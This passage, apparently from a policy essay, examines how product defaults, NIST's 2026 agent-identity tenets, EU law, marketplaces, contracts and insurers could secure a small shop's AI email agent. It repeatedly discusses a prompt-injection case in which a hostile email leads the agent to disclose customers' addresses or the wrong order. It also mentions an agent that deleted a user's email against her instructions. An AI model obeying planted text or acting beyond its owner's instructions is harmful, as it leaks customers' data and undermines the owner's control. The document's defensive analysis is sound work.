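A good product could settle some of the nine security decisions for the shop's agent without asking the owner anything, but for others it needs information about her shop.

| Decision | What a product can settle | What the owner has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the agent | Close the control page to strangers | Who else works in the shop |
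| How people prove who they are | Require a login on the control page | How customers can show that an order is theirs |
| Which credentials it holds | Offer read-only access first | Whether the agent may change orders |
| Which tools it may use | Start with as few as possible | What she wants it to do |
| Where it runs | Provide an isolated machine | Nothing |
| Whose text it trusts | Treat every incoming email as untrusted | Which requests from customers it may act on |
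| Which actions need approval | Hold back actions that nobody can undo | Which of these are routine in her shop |
| What it records | Log every tool request | How long she needs the records |
| Who updates it | Install security fixes | Nothing |

The owner doesn't have to answer the questions in the last column in technical terms. The product could show the question "Where may the agent send information about an order?" with "Only to the address on the order" as the first answer. Ordinary software could then enforce her choice, as in the action selector pattern. The hostile email would fail even if the model followed its instructions, and she wouldn't have to know what prompt injection is.

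A product made for online shops could go further and set this rule by default, because its makers know that each order has a customer with an address. The maker of a general agent framework can't do this, because the same framework might run a calendar assistant or a programming agent. Beginners may therefore be safer with a narrow product that fits their trade, although it will do less. Even then, the shop owner will have some decisions to make. If the shop sells gifts, the person waiting for a parcel is often not the one who ordered it, and only the owner can decide whether the agent may tell the recipient what is inside.

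## What standards and laws can do, and whom they reach

A product for online shops could send order details only to the address on the order, but its makers would first have to decide on this rule. According to the second half of premise 5, standards could lead to such decisions or give builders guidance on how to make them. A standard is a published description of good practice, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

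A standard can make the shop's agent safer only if it states a rule that someone can check, breaking the rule has a consequence, and the rule reaches the person who makes the decision. "The control page must require a login" is clear, and anyone with a browser can check it. But it changes nothing if the owner never reads it and her agent works just as well without a login. If her hosting company refused to connect an unprotected page to the internet, the rule would reach her even if she never read it.

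### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring its advice, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what large customers demand from suppliers and what regulators expect in industries such as banking. In early 2026, NIST started the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led technical standards. Pillsbury expects the initiative to cover security controls, agents' identities and permissions, testing, and how agents from different companies work together.

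According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents to the initiative's request for information repeatedly asked for a version of NIST's general guidance adapted to agents, narrowly limited credentials, and monitoring that allows operators to undo an agent's actions. They also wanted a layer of fixed rules, rather than the model, to determine what an agent may do.

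In February, a NIST centre that demonstrates security technology also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The centre proposes a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access, and asks which existing standards would need to change. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the centre also asked whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time. This question also applies to the shop's agent, which needs access to a different order for each email.

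Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said the concept paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). One response, described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, asks for ways to authorise an agent for a specific task without giving it the user's own password. A shop with one employee is unlikely to have written dozens of pages, so NIST probably heard much more from organisations with security staff than from new builders.

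In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* reported that people commonly give agents their own passwords. Others give an agent a key that doesn't expire, because this is often the fastest way to get a trial running, and then leave the key in a settings file or log. An agent that runs under its owner's account can do everything the owner can, and the records don't show which of them acted. NIST also warns against relying too heavily on approval requests.

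NIST points out that security professionals have been telling people not to share passwords for as long as passwords have existed. This supports the view that builders often give known rules low priority, at least in organisations, which NIST describes as under pressure to show a return on their spending. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which are temporary or permanent keys that programs present instead of a password. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes these guidelines as addressed to federal agencies and cloud providers, so a new builder would benefit mainly through the cloud company she uses.

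NIST's more recent documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. A September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use this term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The new term doesn't mean that the systems have become more capable than people. NIST now calls its project on ordinary business agents *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but the subject is the same.

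### Three design tenets applied to the shop

NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities on 27 October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, which people can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to how risky the agent's actions are.

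The owner would give the shop's agent its own identity by creating separate accounts for it in the mail system and order database. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests how to decide whose authority an agent should carry. An agent that does a job for the business acts as itself. If it does a task for one person, it should also carry that person's identity and do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Thakker's example of an agent working for the business is one that sorts customers' support requests. It can read the queue but change only labels and where each request goes.

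The shop's agent also works for the business, so it should act under its own identity. The owner could then see in her records whether she or the agent had changed an order, and she could cancel the agent's access without changing her own password. But a separate identity doesn't stop the hostile email, because the agent would still disclose the address, under its own name instead of hers.

Temporary access would limit the damage. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives an invented example. An employee asks her company's agent for permission to view the usage dashboard of a customer she is assigned to. The software checks her account and shows her the exact request. Once she confirms it, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she has approved. The permission works for one request and expires if the agent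 doesn't use it.

The shop's software could similarly give the agent permission to read one order, then withdraw that permission a minute later. An attacker could then get at most one customer's address from each email, even if the database held 5,000 orders. But the software can check what Emily may see because she has signed in, whereas the shop's customer has only sent an email. If the attacker supplies someone else's order number, the software may give the agent permission to read only that order, which is the wrong one.

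The owner's database may not offer such permissions. Some services accept only a permanent key, and NIST says these keys give broad access. For these services, Thakker, like Vyskočil and colleagues, would have a separate program add the key to the agent's requests. But he warns that if the program adds the key to every request, an attacker can still use the agent's access without seeing the key.

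The tenet that separates permission from the model's decision covers the hostile email, because it calls for fixed rules, such as sending order details only to the address on the order. NIST doesn't expect any single tenet to be enough against confused-deputy attacks in general. Biometric Update reports that preventing them takes careful delegation, least privilege, separate rules, and access decisions that don't vary from one run to the next.

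NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then publish a practice guide with example systems, details of how to build them, and lessons from laboratory work with commercial products. The guide could turn the principles into settings that people can inspect. Until then, two companies could both claim to follow the tenets even if one gives its agent access for a minute and the other for a month.

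Consumers are the harder group to reach. NIST notes in *Back to the Future* that a business has little or no control over an agent that a customer brings, and that work on linking such agents securely to their users is at an early stage. It concludes that the "secure path" will also need to be the "easy path". A commenter from Atsign similarly argued below the post that people use bad practices because they are the quickest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change this. Atsign sells an alternative, but the argument fits the shop, because the owner is more likely to create a separate account for her agent if it takes one click than if she first has to understand why it matters.

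### Why the October incident practices are for other builders

Eleven days before the tenets, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with fewer safeguards. They may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

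The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Some would be sensible in any shop, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and keeping a short list of places it may connect to. Most of the others are designed for large organisations. The National Law Review lists independent auditors, regular drills, approval by senior leaders before a training run, and "canaries", which are traps that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The practices also include preserving the model and its intermediate versions after an incident, which the shop owner can't do because she rents access to a model and has no copy of it.

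The practices also define a new kind of event, an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition fills a gap that companies had reported to NIST. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

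The hostile email doesn't meet the new definition, because the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. It would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email against her instructions comes closer to a control incident, although the practices were written for organisations, not private users like her.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He points out that about half of the incidents that AI laboratories recently disclosed affected an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the monitoring practice omits the accounts and keys through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.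 The criticism is fair to the October document alone, but NIST's tenets do cover agents' identities and access.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a section on malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. A small business could use a short version with steps for stopping an agent, canceling its keys and finding out which customers to warn.

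### Warnings from China and the Australian-led guidance

Governments can also warn the public directly. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued an alert that OpenClaw posed serious security risks, according to Zheng and colleagues. Because the alert named the product, owners could at least tell that it applied to them. The guidance that six cyber agencies published under Australia's lead covers agents in general. It gives more detail on least privilege and stolen keys, but owners have to work out from its examples whether it applies to their own setup.

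A warning like CNCERT's has no built-in penalty, but it may still change behaviour by frightening owners or embarrassing suppliers. CyberDesserts credited public warnings with part of the apparent fall in exposed OpenClaw instances, though it is unclear how much exposure fell. A warning may do more good if a hosting company reads it. Alibaba Cloud hosted many of the exposed instances, so by changing one ready-made server image it could have protected more owners than an alert that each of them had to find and follow.

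### What EU law requires of different builders

Laws can add the missing penalty. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, entered into force in December 2024 and covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

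| Builder | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who runs an agent for herself | No duties as a user if the use is purely personal | Doesn't apply, because she supplies no product |
| Small firm that makes an email agent for its own use in a visual builder | Customers must know they are dealing with AI, but no specific security duty | Doesn't apply to the firm |
| Unpaid maintainer of open-source software | Mostly exempt | Doesn't apply if the maintainer doesn't make money from the software |
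| Company that sells agent software for customers to install | Duties depend on what the software is for | Full duties as a manufacturer |
| Company that offers a visual builder only as a web service | Duties depend on what the service is for | Usually doesn't apply |

The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets certain public benefits. The duties for these systems start later than the rest of the Act. Answering questions about parcels isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the requirement would not cover the shop's agent. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, so the shop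 could count as one even if it never sells the agent. A notice at the bottom of each email might satisfy the rule, but it would not stop the agent from disclosing the customer's address.

The exemption for hobbyists in Article 2(10) does not cover professional use. If the shop owner builds an agent to sort her family's email and later connects it to the shop, she loses the exemption, even though the software is the same. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited by the Act or subject to disclosure requirements under Article 50.

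The Cyber Resilience Act does more for new builders, because it puts the duties on the manufacturer. Products must come with a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, a company that sold an agent in the EU without a login on its control page would probably have to explain why it considered that default secure.

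Under the Act, a party's duties for OpenClaw's code depend on its role. Volunteers who contribute to the code don't become manufacturers. A foundation that supports open-source software meant for commercial use can count as a "steward", which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities but can't be fined. A company that sells its own version in the EU is a manufacturer and must check the open-source parts it uses. An owner who downloads the free version therefore gets less legal protection than one who buys a commercial version.

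The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves a gap in its coverage of web services. It covers a manufacturer's online service if a product needs that service to work, but not websites and cloud services in general. Medium-sized and large cloud companies come under the NIS2 Directive, which deals with the security of their own systems. The Act may therefore not require the provider of a visual builder that runs entirely in a browser to give its customers' agents secure defaults.

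Prompt injection will also be difficult to fit into the Act. A missing login is a flaw that a manufacturer can fix before selling the product, but it is less clear whether a model's tendency to follow planted text counts as a "known exploitable" flaw. If it does, a strict reading could keep most general-purpose agents off the market, since nobody can completely remove that tendency. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could comply and still sell the shop an agent that discloses addresses. Authorities could avoid both results by judging what the product lets the model do when it follows planted text.

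The General Data Protection Regulation, which is older than either of these, most clearly covers the leaked address. Since 2018, it has required businesses to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures. A shop in the EU would also have to report a serious leak to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it. The law applies to the owner and has penalties, but the requirement for "appropriate" measures doesn't specify that she must check the recipient's address. Many small businesses know they must protect customer data, so her difficulty would be working out what this means for an agent.

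### Routes to people who never read standards

Other organisations can pass a rule on to a builder without her having to read it. They differ in how much of her agent they can see and in what they can do if it is unsafe.

| Route | What happens if the agent or add-on breaks the rule | Would it reach the shop owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework or product default | The agent doesn't start, or the owner has to change a setting deliberately | Yes, when she installs or updates the product |
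| Marketplace admission | The marketplace rejects the add-on | Only through the skills she installs |
| Model provider's terms | The provider closes her account | Yes, if she uses a hosted model |
| Employer's policy | The employer blocks the agent or disciplines the builder | No, because she is her own employer |
| Procurement | The supplier loses a contract | Indirectly, if the supplier improves the product for everyone |
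| Insurance | The insurer charges more or refuses a claim | Only if she has suitable insurance |

Product defaults have the most direct effect. OpenClaw's mandatory login, for example, works even if the owner disagrees with it or doesn't know about it. A new default helps new owners at once, but it helps existing owners only after they install an update, which many OpenClaw owners had not done by early February. The maker can also reverse the default.

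A marketplace can only check what passes through it, so it can protect users by refusing known malware but can do nothing about an agent's database password. The low agreement between ClawHub's scanners also makes enforcement harder, because an author could follow the rules and still have a skill rejected. Marketplaces could avoid some of these mistaken rejections by refusing skills for clear reasons, such as a hidden download, and asking a person to review the rest.

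Model providers can reach almost every builder who doesn't run a model herself. Their terms could forbid agents without a login, but providers would have trouble finding such agents, because the text and tool descriptions that an agent sends to the model don't show whether a stranger can open the control page or whether the order credential is read-only. A provider could close an account after a reported attack, but by then the customer's address would have leaked. A builder could also move to an open model that runs on her own computer.

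Employers can inspect more. If an administrator requires sign-in in Copilot Studio, for example, the requirement applies whether or not employees have read the company's policy. This works only for agents on the company's platform, and many firms also have agents they don't know about. A strict rule could push employees towards tools that the administrator can't see. To avoid this, an employer has to make the approved product useful enough for people to choose it.

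Large customers can put conditions in their contracts. Participants in a May NIST workshop called for stronger terms on incident reporting and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a government department refuses to buy a visual builder that lacks separate agent accounts, the vendor could add them, and the shop might then get them too. But the vendor could limit the feature to its most expensive plan, and then the contract would protect only the department.

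The password experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues give some evidence that customers' demands change what programmers do. Asking for security led more freelancers to protect the passwords, but most of those asked still fell short of good industry practice. A contract that merely requires "secure" software might have the same result. If the contract named the method for protecting passwords and the client tested for it, a freelancer who used Base64 would have to correct the work before being paid.

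Insurance could work in a similar way. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the October definitions to influence contracts, lawsuits and insurers' questionnaires, and the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. The owner might learn a rule she hadn't heard of from a question about logins, but probably not from one about "SI control incidents", which she could answer wrongly in good faith. An insurer that checked her control page from outside would get a more reliable answer, though it still wouldn't know what the agent does with an email.

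Small shops already follow the card industry's security rules because their contracts with payment processors require it. Many comply by using a payment page run by a specialist, so that card numbers never reach their own computers. A similar arrangement could work for AI agents if payment or shop-software companies admitted only agents that passed a few tests. Shop owners could then choose from approved agents without having to judge their security themselves.

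There is little direct evidence that any of these routes has made agents safer. Even the effect of OpenClaw's login rule is unknown. Researchers could track a fixed group of installations before and after a default changes, and count how many owners update, how many turn the protection off, and how many agents can still be reached without a login. The effect of contracts would be harder to study because companies that demand more security may already have more careful suppliers.

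### Whether standards should come early or late

Galluzzo says that standards are normally much more mature by the time NIST begins a project like this one, which is a reason for caution. Most people who responded to NIST wanted to build on existing identity standards, but others want a new approach. In a comment on *Back to the Future*, someone from Hushmesh, a company working on such an approach, argued that existing systems require each party to take too much on trust once agents work across several organisations. If such critics are right, compulsory standards based on current methods could make a better design harder to introduce.

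Early standards may also favour those who help write them. Pillsbury encourages financial institutions to take part because they may be able to shape the standards before those standards influence purchasing and supervision. A bank might reasonably ask for a central register of all its agents. If this became a general requirement, the shop owner would have to pay to keep a register of her one agent, and she would learn nothing new from it.

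But waiting also has drawbacks. NIST observed people sharing passwords and using permanent keys because these made agents easier to start. Every agent built this way adds a credential that someone will later have to replace, and products may come to depend on these practices. If a company's database accepts only one permanent key, a standard published next year won't give thousands of existing agents narrower access. The company will have to change the database, and each owner will have to reconnect their agent.

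Security rules can cost less in total if they apply to vendors rather than to each business that uses the product. Suppose a thorough security test costs €20,000. If a vendor pays for it and 10,000 shops use the product, the cost is €2 per shop. If each shop instead has to pay for even a simple €200 test, they will spend €2 million in total. An unpaid open-source maintainer has no customers to share the €20,000 with, which is a good reason for the Cyber Resilience Act's exemption. The vendor's test can't establish whether each shop owner has chosen sensible permissions, so the vendor should test the defaults and clearly explain the choices left to the owner.

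Regulators could now require vendors to put a login on the control page and provide a way to cancel keys, since both are useful whether or not researchers find a better defence against prompt injection. They could leave the method of defence open and still ask vendors to show what a deceived agent would be able to do. A vendor can test this without claiming that its model is never deceived.
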